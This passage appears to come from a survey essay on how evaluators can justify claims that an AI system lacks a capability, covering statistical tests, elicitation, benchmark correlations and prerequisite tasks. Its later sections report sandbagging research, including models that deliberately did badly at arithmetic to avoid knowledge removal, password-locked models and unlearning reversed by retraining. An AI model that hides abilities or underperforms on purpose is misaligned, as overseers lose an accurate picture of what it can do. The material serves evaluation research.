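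With an ordinary test, the tester has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because someone who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good will claim absence too often. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a method that lets testers choose each new test in response to earlier ones and stop at any moment. The method tests two competing hypotheses, that the system has no failure modes and that the auditor will find one. If an audit ends with neither rejected, the result is inconclusive, which is a better entry than "absent" for many short evaluations.

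The risk of error grows with the number of capabilities tested. If a developer runs 20 separate tests, each with a 5 percent risk of wrongly declaring a capability absent, and the model is right at the threshold on all of them, the chance of making this mistake at least once is 64 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which would raise the requirement for each capability from 299 clean trials to 597.

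When they applied their tests to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the policy claims based on them. The systems may well have lacked the capabilities, but the evaluations were too small to show it, and the evaluators could have calculated this before running them.

Designing a test for absence is better than just reporting zero successes, mainly because the tester must state what rate would be dangerous. But it only addresses bad luck in sampling. If a model fails because it has no web browser, even a perfectly designed test will lead the tester to conclude that the capability is absent, and more trials will make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

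### When a negative result settles the matter

Some negative results are conclusive. If an airline's database lists every reservation and the passenger's name isn't in it, the agent did not book the flight. We don't need to estimate a probability, because the search covered every place a booking could be.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) states that a "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete and its scope includes everything the question covers. Its example is a search for a phrase in the titles of a conference's papers. A full index of the conference justifies a "no" if the phrase isn't there, but the top 20 results of a keyword search don't. A full index of the main track doesn't either if the question was about all tracks, because its scope is too narrow.

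Language models from three families answered pairs of questions that differed only in whether the evidence covered the whole question. The models often answered "no" when the right answer was "unknown", especially when the text hinted, but didn't state, that a list was partial. Changing the instructions mostly replaced this mistake with the opposite one. Like the main-track index, a thorough exam of S4–S5 covers only part of the question, so a doctor who concludes from it that nothing works below the injury makes the same mistake as the models.

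Incomplete coverage can still be very useful. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99 percent of people report no burglaries with one where 10 percent do. The 99 percent figure is much stronger evidence that there were no burglaries, because few people are left who could have been burgled, but only if those who answered told the truth.

For most capabilities, though, there are far too many possible tasks to test them all. Wu and colleagues prove that when a capability means getting every task in a huge family right, all of a model's errors can lie in the part nobody tested. If the tasks are strings of 40 binary digits, there are about a trillion of them, and finding one of 1,000 errors could take about a billion queries. The same reasoning applies to a system that fails almost every task but succeeds on a few that nobody tried. This is a worst case, and real systems are seldom this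 hard to test. Wu and colleagues also show that a tester needs far fewer queries when the conditions of interest overlap enough for one well-chosen sample to represent them all. Without some known relation between the conditions, testing them together takes nearly as many queries as testing each one separately.

Anatomy provides some of that missing structure for the spinal cord. A surgeon who can see that the cord is severed knows, without testing each tract, that none carries a signal across the gap. But this conclusion covers only the cord, not a possible bypass route such as the vagus nerve.

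## What it means to say that an AI system lacks a capability

A surgeon's statement that no signal crosses a severed spinal cord has a clear meaning, but the statement that an AI system can't multiply two 12-digit numbers is less clear. The speaker may mean that the system got the answer wrong once, or that nobody could ever get the right answer out of it. One wrong answer is enough to support the first meaning but not the second.

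### When a model counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from a definition they think most AI researchers use without stating. Under this definition, a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt. They think this is too broad. A user could tell a model to output 57 whatever the question, then ask for 23 + 34. The model would get the sum right every time without doing any addition.

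Their own definition is that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They don't assume that a language model has intentions. An answer counts as an attempt at addition if adding the numbers is the best explanation for it, and an evaluator can check this by changing the question. The answer should change if 23 becomes 24, but not if "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". The model told to output 57 fails this check because its answer stays at 57 whatever the numbers are. A wrong answer can still count as an attempt, since a model can try to add and fail.

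The evaluator then discards answers that weren't attempts and counts the successes among the rest. This handles refusals sensibly. Developers train chatbots to decline requests for hate speech, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries, since clever prompts or a little more training can bring the hate speech back. But the evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more answers, and if a model never tries, there is nothing to count. Harding and Sharadin concede that if no prompt could get hate speech out of a model, people would want to say it had lost the ability, though it might still have the ability under Harding and Sharadin's definition. To fix this, they suggest counting only actions the model has some real chance of taking.

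The words "under some set of conditions" make a capability's absence hard to establish, because an evaluator would have to rule out every possible set and cannot try them all.

### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance applies to people as well as machines. An expert on Ming vases who misjudges one in bad light still has the expertise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a psychological test because she misunderstands the question. A language model that can't answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, because researchers often give human volunteers instructions and practice trials but give the model only the question.

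A model's defenders can use this distinction to excuse any failure by blaming the test, but an evaluator can check a specific excuse. If someone thinks the answer format caused the failure, the evaluator can change the format and see whether the model succeeds.

### Four things that "it cannot" may mean

The sentence "it cannot do X" can express at least four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

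1. It failed this test.
2. It fails whatever the prompt.
3. It fails even with tools and many attempts.
4. It would still fail after modest further training.

Multiplying two 12-digit numbers shows how the answer can change from one claim to the next.

A badly chosen test can guarantee failure. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models multiplication problems in the bare form "12 × 34 =" and cut off each answer after ten tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. The models got between 25 and 61 percent of the 16,991 problems right. Ten tokens were plenty for these problems, the largest of which multiplied a three-digit number by a four-digit one. But the product of two 12-digit numbers has 23 or 24 digits, and the Qwen models in the study write each digit as a separate token. With a ten-token limit, they would fail every problem of that size,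 however good they were at arithmetic.

Even the wrong answers contained some information. Those from one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1 percent on average. When this model got the tens digit wrong, its digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 93 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent by chance. The Llama and Gemma models did not show this pattern. A score that counts only exact answers would hide this difference between the models.

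A better prompt can improve a model's results a great deal, mainly by letting the model write out its working. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without written reasoning, most models get more than 90 percent of 3-digit multiplications right, but even leading models can't do 5-digit ones. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models did better at multiplication only when they could reason at length, using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

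The length of the numbers that models can handle also depends on which models the evaluator tests, and when. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models scored above 50 percent on numbers of up to 8 digits, and every model failed at 15 digits. In June 2026, *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check on a personal website, recorded perfect scores for three newer models on problems of up to 9 digits by 9 digits.

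The same website had reported in May 2025 that no model could solve the nine-digit problem. But its answer key was wrong at the time, because the programming language JavaScript had rounded the product. A correct answer may therefore have counted as a failure. The 2026 update did not include a rerun of the older models, so the 2025 results can't show whether those models lacked the ability.

A model that can run Python needs only one line of code to multiply whole numbers of any length exactly. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested addition of numbers with up to 100 digits, and accuracy fell well below 100 percent for every model except the one that could run code. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating elaborate surrounding software as part of a new system. This answers the objection that Python is doing the arithmetic, as long as the evaluator says which system the claim is about. *A Conceptual Framework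 for AI Capability Evaluations* lists tools, token limits and the model's version among the things an evaluator should specify.

Repeated attempts can help even without tools. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested models on multiplication in base 7. At one problem size, R1-14B solved 14 percent of the problems on the first attempt and 84 percent within 32 attempts. If the model had a 14 percent chance of solving each problem on every attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would have solved more than 99 percent within 32 attempts. Some problems must therefore have been much harder for the model than others.

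An average score doesn't show whether a model is unable to solve some problems or solves them unreliably. A model that always solves the same six problems out of ten scores 60 percent, as does a model that solves each of the ten 60 percent of the time. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) counts tasks that a model no longer solves on any attempt as lost capability, and tasks that it solves only on some attempts as lost reliability.

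Researchers also disagree about how often a model must succeed to count as having a capability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt is above a small threshold, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success, though they accept that for a harmful ability even one success may be a concern. A model that multiplied 12-digit numbers correctly once in 500 tries would be useless as a calculator because the user, unlike someone breaking into a server, couldn't tell which attempt had worked.

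Whether a system would still fail after further training depends on the kind of training. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small networks to multiply pairs of 4-digit numbers. A network trained only on problems and answers got less than 1 percent right, and a larger one did no better. The smaller network learned the digits at each end of the answer but failed to learn most of the middle ones, which each depend on many pairs of digits.

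One training method includes the working in the training examples at first, then removes it a little at a time until only the problem and the answer remain. A two-layer network trained this way got every answer right. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports that a network with 321 adjustable numbers can multiply if its designer arranges the digits in a grid instead of a line. A failed training run is therefore evidence against one method of training, and a different method may still work.

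### Does training reveal an ability or teach one?

The best argument that light training reveals an existing ability is that there was too little training to teach a new one. Harding and Sharadin accept this as indirect evidence when the extra training uses very little computing power compared with the original training. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50 examples of 12-digit multiplication, and it then solves new problems it couldn't solve before. There are more than 10^23 possible problems, so the model can't have memorized the answers, and 50 examples give it very little to learn a general method from. It probably had most of what it needed before the extra training. The argument about spinal stimulation was similar, since three men moved their legs within 11 days and nerve fibers don't regrow across an injury that fast.

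However, training that uses little computing power compared with a leading model's original training can still be enough to teach a skill from scratch. The two-layer network learned 4-digit multiplication perfectly, and training a network that small takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train a leading model. A large model could learn the same skill during additional training that takes up a negligible part of its developer's budget. Harding and Sharadin also treat the model after training as a different model, because they see only a difference of degree between adjusting a model and training a new one.

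Long calculations make it harder to say whether a model lacks a capability. Multiplying two 12-digit numbers by hand takes 144 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions. If a model gets each multiplication right 96 percent of the time, independently, it gets all 144 right only 0.3 percent of the time. If further training raises its accuracy on each step to 99.9 percent, it gets them all right 87 percent of the time. The model would then usually complete a calculation that it almost never completed before, without having learned any new kind of step.

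*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) examines this question for reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful answers. It treats a task as effectively beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts, but notes that the true success rate could still be about 2.3 percent. A model with a 0.3 percent success rate would fail all 128 attempts about 70 percent of the time, so a researcher could easily mistake improved accuracy for a new skill.

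A control would help separate the explanations. The evaluator could give the same extra training to a similar model known to lack the skill. If that model learned just as quickly, the training alone would probably be enough to teach the skill.

For some decisions, the amount of training needed to bring out an ability matters more than whether the model already had it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone with enough computing power can train it further. A criminal could use a dangerous ability gained this way whether or not the model had it before. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by the computing power needed, which is more useful here than a yes or no.

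### What published claims leave out

Readers often can't tell which kind of "cannot" a study supports. *Frontier Lag* searched 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It could process the full text of about a quarter of these.

| What the paper should have stated | Share of full texts that stated it |
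|---|---|
| The date of the test | 18.4 percent of 4,757 |
| Whether reasoning mode was on, for models that have one | 21.2 percent of 524 |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6 percent |

Either reasoning mode or tools could determine a model's result on multiplication. Yet an estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested, and the odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23 percent a year.

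The median paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on the index the audit used. This figure is uncertain because the auditors had to estimate most of the test dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model scored on the index, the gap was only about a third as large.

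The audit found no sign that papers with negative conclusions tested especially outdated models. It did not rerun any tests on newer models, so it can't show how many of the conclusions were wrong. An AI model extracted the data from the papers, and two people coded a sample by hand to check its work.

### When a system may not be trying

The spinal exam depends on the patient's effort too, since a patient who doesn't try to squeeze the examiner's finger may get the same result as one who can't. AI models can also hold back. CeSIA describes an experiment in which several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, deliberately did badly at arithmetic after researchers told them that a high score would lead to the removal of their knowledge.

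Harding and Sharadin's check could miss this. If a model worked out the right product and then added 1, its answers would still change with the numbers and stay the same when the evaluator reworded the question, so it would appear to be trying. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that evaluators may sometimes need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

A model may also recognize a test on its own, but recognizing a test doesn't mean that it will hold back.

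## Whether failing an easier task rules out an AI capability

The task that safety testers worry about may be too dangerous or too slow to test directly, so they often test an easier one. If the system fails it, they infer that it can't do the harder task either. For example, if a model can't multiply 3 by 4, there seems little point in testing it on two 12-digit numbers.

A prerequisite task is an easier task that testers think a system must be able to do to have the capability. If they are right, a system that truly cannot do the task lacks the capability. An indicator task provides weaker evidence, because its score only tends to rise and fall with the capability. For example, shoe size is an indicator of reading ability in children, since older children have bigger feet and read better, but a child with small feet may read very well.

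Doctors use S4–S5 in both ways. In the argument from lamination, feeling there is almost a prerequisite, because the sacral fibers are assumed to fail last. The registry studies use it as an indicator that helps predict recovery, and this use has much better evidence. The closest AI equivalent would be an easy task that every system with the dangerous capability can do.

### Why a few tests might be enough

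Language models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) usually do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Eight of the benchmarks had enough scores in common to compare, and the scores on every pair were positively correlated. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.96 and averaged 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

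Krakauer then looked for a general factor, a single number for each model that explains as much of the difference in scores as possible. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. One factor explained 90 percent of the variation in their scores, compared with the 40 to 60 percent that researchers typically find in tests of people. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found 66 percent in a sample of 591 models.

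Release date could produce this pattern, just as age links shoe size to reading, because later models are better at everything than early ones. To check, Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark's scores. One factor still explained 77 percent of the remaining variation, so models that are unusually good at one thing for their release date tend to be unusually good at others too.

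A few questions can also stand in for a long test. The usual method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing and places models and questions on the same scale. In its simplest form, a model's chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If a model answers questions of some difficulty correctly 10 percent of the time, its predicted chance on questions three units harder is about half a percent. If all tasks lay on one scale, testers could rule out success on hard tasks by testing the model on easier ones.

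The method often works well. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared model rankings based on small subsets of questions with rankings based on the full tests. In one version of the method, the median correlation was 0.971 and the lowest was 0.915. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) suggests 100 to 1,000 questions as the practical subset size, although several of its 12 models date from 2023. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) tested the simple formula on model families that were not used to set the difficulty values. The formula predicted scores well on legal, medical and mathematical tests, but much worse on a translation test.

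### Does the pattern hold for recent models?

The general factor may be weakening, but the most recent group has only four models, far too few to establish a decline. Krakauer divided the models by release date and analyzed four of the benchmarks. One factor explained 92 percent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among the next seven, and 64 percent among four released since September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. Scores for four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so one factor would explain at least a third of the variation in the last group even if the scores were random.

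A larger study gives better evidence that the pattern has lasted. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation. It came out in March 2026, and Krakauer's scores stop in December 2025, so neither study covers models released since the spring.

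Newer models are also harder to study in this way. Once leading models all score above 90 percent on a benchmark, their scores hardly differ, which leaves little to correlate. Researchers then need new benchmarks, and they can't assume the old correlations carry over. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research were becoming harder to measure.

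The choice of benchmarks matters too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, notes that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the result. Near-duplicates also make a general factor look stronger. Haznitrama and colleagues take their 75 percent partly as a sign that existing benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, testers can infer little from that figure about abilities those benchmarks leave out.

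### How much a low indicator score rules out

Even when scores on two tests are strongly correlated, a model can score low on one and high on the other. If scores follow a bell curve, a model one standard deviation below average on the indicator does worse than about 84 percent of models, and the correlation determines its chance of scoring above average on the other test.

| Correlation found by Krakauer | Value | Chance of being above average on the other test |
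|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) and reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 0.96 | 0.03% |
| Average over all pairs | 0.82 | 8% |
| Average among the four models released since September 2024 | 0.43 | 32% |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) and harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.04 | 48% |

The two lowest correlations come from very few models, so they could be far off. But even the 8 percent in the second row would be a lot to overlook if the other test measured something dangerous.

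These correlations also depend on how developers build their models. Krakauer notes that the models share much of their training data and that companies train with the well-known benchmarks in mind, either of which could make scores rise together without a common mechanism. Principal component analysis, the method behind the 90 percent figure, can't show whether such a mechanism exists. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that it only summarizes the scores, whereas data can contradict a model of underlying abilities. If skills rise together because developers train for all of them at once, a small model trained only for hacking might not follow the pattern.

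The results on short tests don't help much with this problem, because each subset estimates only the score on the test it came from. A hundred general-knowledge questions can't measure a model's ability to break into a server. A subset that ranks models well can also get their scores wrong. In the study across languages, one way of choosing questions understated accuracy on the general-knowledge test by about 6 percentage points, and another overstated it by about 8. A claim that a capability is absent depends on a model's level of ability rather than its rank, since ten models ranked by hacking skill could all be dangerous or all be harmless.

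Item response theory has trouble with the hardest tasks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which tries to shorten a set of 5,255 safety-test questions, explains that the estimated difficulty of a question that no model answers correctly drifts toward infinity. The data show that the question is harder than anything the models can do, but not by how much. Similarly, nobody can measure how well an indicator predicts a dangerous capability that no model has yet shown, because there are no models with the capability to compare with those without it. Doctors didn't have this problem, because they could follow both patients who recovered and patients who didn't.

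### What Barnett and Thiergart say a prerequisite test assumes

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that an existing model's failure on an easier task is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the easier one. A single unanticipated way to do the dangerous task without the easier one defeats the argument. They think testers could perhaps justify assuming that the easier task is necessary for human misuse, if the testers understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify this assumption for an AI system acting on its own, which might use a method that no human would.

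Developers also use easier tasks to predict what future models will be able to do. They look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before a dangerous one, and plan to stop or add safeguards when a model shows them. This plan works only if developers know which capabilities are precursors and these appear early enough to leave time to act.

Barnett and Thiergart give the example that a model will probably be able to do basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Few prerequisites are more reliable, but this one is now of little use because every leading model can program. An easier task is more likely to be a necessary step, but fewer systems fail it. Testing whether a system can write a working attack on a known software flaw would rule out more systems, but it is less obvious that a dangerous system needs this ability.

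An easier capability can also appear at the same time as a harder one if one improvement produces both. In the earlier multiplication example, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 96 to 99.9 percent took it from almost never solving a 12-digit problem to usually solving it. On ten-digit problems, the same improvement would raise its success rate from about 2 to 90 percent. A tester who used ten-digit problems as an early warning for 12-digit ones might find that the model could solve neither in one test and both in the next.

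The time a developer has to act depends on how often it tests and on the gap between the two capabilities. Suppose the precursor appears four months before the dangerous capability, and the developer tests every three months. If the precursor appears the day after a test, the developer finds out three months later and has one month left. With a two-month gap, both could turn up in the same test. Barnett and Thiergart add in their later paper that better algorithms or improvements made after training can close the gap without any increase in training computation.

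Such gaps may be short, judging by figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in March, OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they were completing 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, a higher rate than on the shorter tasks seven months earlier. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the increase may not reflect better agents.

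### Uneven ability

Between August 1 and October 18, 2026, the same agents succeeded without human intervention on an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for model inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). A tester who used the inference and serving tasks as a sentinel for AI research in general would have badly underestimated the agents' ability to monitor training runs.

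A sentinel test can still work when scores are uneven across tasks. If monitoring were easier than writing serving code for every system, testers could expect a system that failed at monitoring to fail at writing serving code too. That inference is less reliable when the order of difficulty changes from one system to another.

In a puzzle about finding the missing piece of a pattern, Haznitrama and colleagues found that the easier answer format depended on the model. When the models chose from eight options, GPT-5 got 54 percent correct and Claude Sonnet 4 got 56 percent. When they had to write the answer themselves, GPT-5 rose to 60.5 percent and Claude fell to 38.5 percent. Claude ran without its reasoning mode in both formats, which may explain some of its weakness but not why its score fell while GPT-5's rose.

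What people find easy is also a poor guide to what a model will find easy. The human volunteers got about 44 percent of these puzzles right when the patterns were written in symbols, while people in an earlier study got 81 percent right when the patterns were pictures. The models generally did better with text. In a wider comparison of what made tasks hard, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people. The other eight models showed no relationship or the reverse pattern. A tester who picks a prerequisite because it feels basic therefore relies on a human order of difficulty that most of these models did not share.

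The picture puzzles also show that a general factor can miss some abilities. The models' combined scores on the study's three kinds of test correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, but their scores on the picture puzzles alone correlated at 0.09. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from at most ten models, but it doesn't support using standard benchmarks to judge visual reasoning.

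### Bypass routes in AI

A capability need not show up at the test point if the system can bypass the tested step. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent can break into a company's server, and assumes that it must first find an unknown flaw in the server's software. Even if the agent finds none, it might get in with a stolen password, a published attack on an old flaw, or an email that persuades an employee to let it in.

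A model can also use a tool for a step it can't do itself. If it can't multiply, it can call Python, so failing at multiplication doesn't show that it can't do an engineering calculation. Krakauer suggests that models increasingly rely on tools for reasoning and that this has weakened the general factor. That may be right, but benchmark scores alone can't show why the correlations changed.

A model can sometimes do a task without an ability that people need for it, even one as basic as memory. In one of the tests by Haznitrama and colleagues, the player has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes needlessly. People have to remember which boxes they have tried. The models keep no memory between turns, so the researchers gave them the full list of earlier moves each time. A tester who first gave the models a memory test might have concluded that they couldn't play, yet some of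 them played almost perfectly. Adding a written description to the picture of the boxes raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989 out of 1. The description added no new information but made the information in the picture easier to use.

A model may also learn the missing step during the task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system might narrowly fail tests of every component skill and still reach the required level by learning from material in its instructions. An attacker who supplies a manual and worked examples may get further than a tester who supplied neither.

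Finally, an agent that fails a task alone may be able to finish it with a little help from a person. OpenAI's estimates leave out such tasks because they count only those that agents completed without human intervention. A test that an agent has to pass alone is appropriate for judging what it could do if it escaped human control, but it can seriously understate what a criminal could do with the agent's help, because the criminal can take over whenever the agent gets stuck.

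### When a step really is necessary

An easier task is a prerequisite for a capability only if no system can have the capability without being able to do the task. Testers can look for counterexamples by checking whether any system that has the capability fails the task, or by blocking a system's ability to do the task and checking whether the capability remains. Similarly, researchers cut the known genital nerves in rats and found that some responses remained. One counterexample shows that the task isn't necessary. Finding none is reassuring only if the testers tried systems that work in different ways.

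Some steps are necessary no matter how the system works. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proves that if two situations look identical to a system, no amount of reasoning will make it respond to them differently. Suppose a system has to say whether two tossed coins match but can see only the first. It will be right half the time however well it reasons, but it may get every answer right if it can also see the second coin.

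Such limits come from what a system can observe and do, so testers can often check them directly. An agent with no connection to a server can't break into it, however skilled it is. This is the closest AI equivalent to a severed spinal cord, and it has a similar weakness. The conclusion holds only if testers haven't missed a connection and nobody adds one later. It also describes the agent's circumstances rather than its skill, so a model that can't reach the server now may be able to break into it once connected.

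### Where the analogy breaks

Doctors have a physical reason to test at S4–S5, because anatomists know the order of the segments along the spinal cord. Nobody has a comparable map of a model's skills, and Barnett and Thiergart say there are no good methods for showing that certain AI capabilities will arise before others.

Correlations between benchmarks change over time, so they are a poor substitute for the map of the spinal cord, on which the thigh is always above the foot. After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science was 0.92 among models released in the year to March 2024, but 0.13 among those released in the following six months. Some other relationships hardly changed, and both samples were small, so part of the shift could be noise.

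Doctors also measure an injury against what an uninjured person can do. An AI system has no normal set of abilities to compare with. Its developer may have trained it heavily in one skill and hardly at all in another that most people would learn first.

### Can a limited number of probes bound the rest?

Liu also proposes a way to work out the limits of a system's untested abilities without a map of its skills. The system faces a fixed list of situations and chooses from a fixed set of actions in each. For each probe, the testers choose a scoring rule and find the best score they can get from the system. Each result rules out some ways the system might be able to behave. With enough probes, the testers can predict its best score on a task they never tried.

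Suppose testers want to predict a system's best score on any new task to within about seven percentage points, where the tasks involve ten situations with two possible actions in each. Liu's formula guarantees that about 3.5 × 10^25 probes would be enough. Fewer may often be enough, but Liu also proves that the number needed in the worst case rises steeply as testers demand more precision. Testers would need only ten exact probes to record what the system does by default in those situations. The difficulty comes from trying to describe everything that people could get it to do.

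Liu derives a simpler limit for open-ended use. Even if the system has only one fixed way of behaving, with two possible actions in each situation, the worst-case error is half the share of use that the testers haven't covered. If they tested situations that make up 90 percent of use, their estimate of the system's behavior can be off by as much as 5 percentage points on average. If no situation ever recurs exactly, as in free conversation, the worst-case error stays at 50 points however many probes they run. They could get the same worst-case error without testing by guessing that each action is equally likely.

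Real systems are usually easier to predict than Liu's worst case because they tend to behave similarly in similar situations, which can't be assumed in the worst case. But testers who rely on that similarity need evidence for it, especially when a slightly different prompt can bring out a different ability. Even an estimate with a small average error could be completely wrong about a dangerous request that makes up one in a million uses.

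The method is most useful for a product with a short list of known uses, such as a system that approves or rejects standard forms. It can't replace elicitation, because each probe has to bring out close to the system's best performance. The bounds also depend on the system's tools, inputs and computing budget staying the same, so a developer who later adds a web browser has to establish them again.

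## Experiments in which tests missed what an AI system could do

Liu's bounds hold only if each probe brings out close to the best a system can do. To find out how often tests fall short of that, researchers need a system whose ability they already know, as they had with the laser test on the hands. Unlike doctors, AI researchers can build a model that has an ability but doesn't normally show it, and then see which tests find it.

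### Models built to hide an ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to answer like a much weaker model when it didn't. A tester without the password saw only the weak answers. The researchers had the password, so they could measure how much ability the tester should have found. The tasks included writing code, solving math problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. The models were small by current standards, with about seven billion weights.

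A little further training usually restored the hidden ability. For tasks with long answers, one correct example often restored most of the performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the model can learn more from an answer that is a whole program than from a single letter, which it can also memorize.

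The examples had to be good. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weak model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they could with the password, no matter how many examples the researchers used. This is a problem for testing the most capable systems, since there may be nobody who can write examples at the level of the hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by training it on examples from an earlier Claude model, and they think their result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

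Testers who lack good examples can instead reward a model for its own correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. It worked much less well in math when the locked model was imitating a model that rarely solved a problem, because there were so few correct answers to reward.

Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password, but training on a subject that had never been locked did little. A tester who trains the model on something harmless to avoid dangerous material may therefore miss the dangerous ability.

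Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every model built to underperform, while prompting did so unreliably. The same training also raised the scores of some ordinary models, so a higher score after training is weak evidence that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

Models built to hide an ability may also be easier to unlock than ordinary ones. A little training may be enough to remove a simple rule like a password, while an ordinary model may fail for more complicated reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained most of their models to do the tasks especially well before hiding the ability, so it may have been unusually easy to bring back. In a small experiment, models that had learned the password rule from the start of their training took two to four times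 as much data to unlock as models that had learned it at the end. The recovery rates show how well further training works on password locks, but nobody knows how well they carry over to abilities that were not hidden on purpose.

### Facts that ordinary models store but can't recall

Ordinary models also fail to show some of what they have learned. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asking it to continue. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions. For example, a model might be asked where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

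GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly. So a quiz that doesn't allow reasoning can miss a good deal of knowledge, even in a leading model that nobody has tampered with.

Part of the gap between stored and recalled facts comes from how the two were defined. A fact counted as stored if the model usually got it right on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if the model usually got all four questions right. A model with a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get all four right only 66 percent of the time. Testing with a single question would therefore miss fewer stored facts than the figures suggest.

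The answer format also mattered. Models were worse at producing answers to reversed questions than to direct ones, but they were equally good at picking the answers to both from a list. A tester who used only open questions would have concluded that the models lacked facts they could recognize.

### Removed knowledge that comes back

Developers sometimes want a model to lack knowledge of a subject, such as dangerous viruses. In unlearning, they train a finished model to stop answering correctly on that subject while keeping everything else it knows. If the model then fails a quiz on the subject, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but no longer produce it.

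Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a test that helps to separate these possibilities. They tried to remove a set of facts from Llama 3.1 8B, retrained the model on 80 percent of them, and tested it on the other 20 percent. The two parts had as little information in common as possible. If the model gets the other 20 percent right again, it probably had those facts all along, since the retraining didn't supply them.

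| Facts removed | Method | Correct before removal | After removal | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Older (RMU) | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Cybersecurity | Newer combination | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Biology | Older (RMU) | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Biology | Newer combination | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
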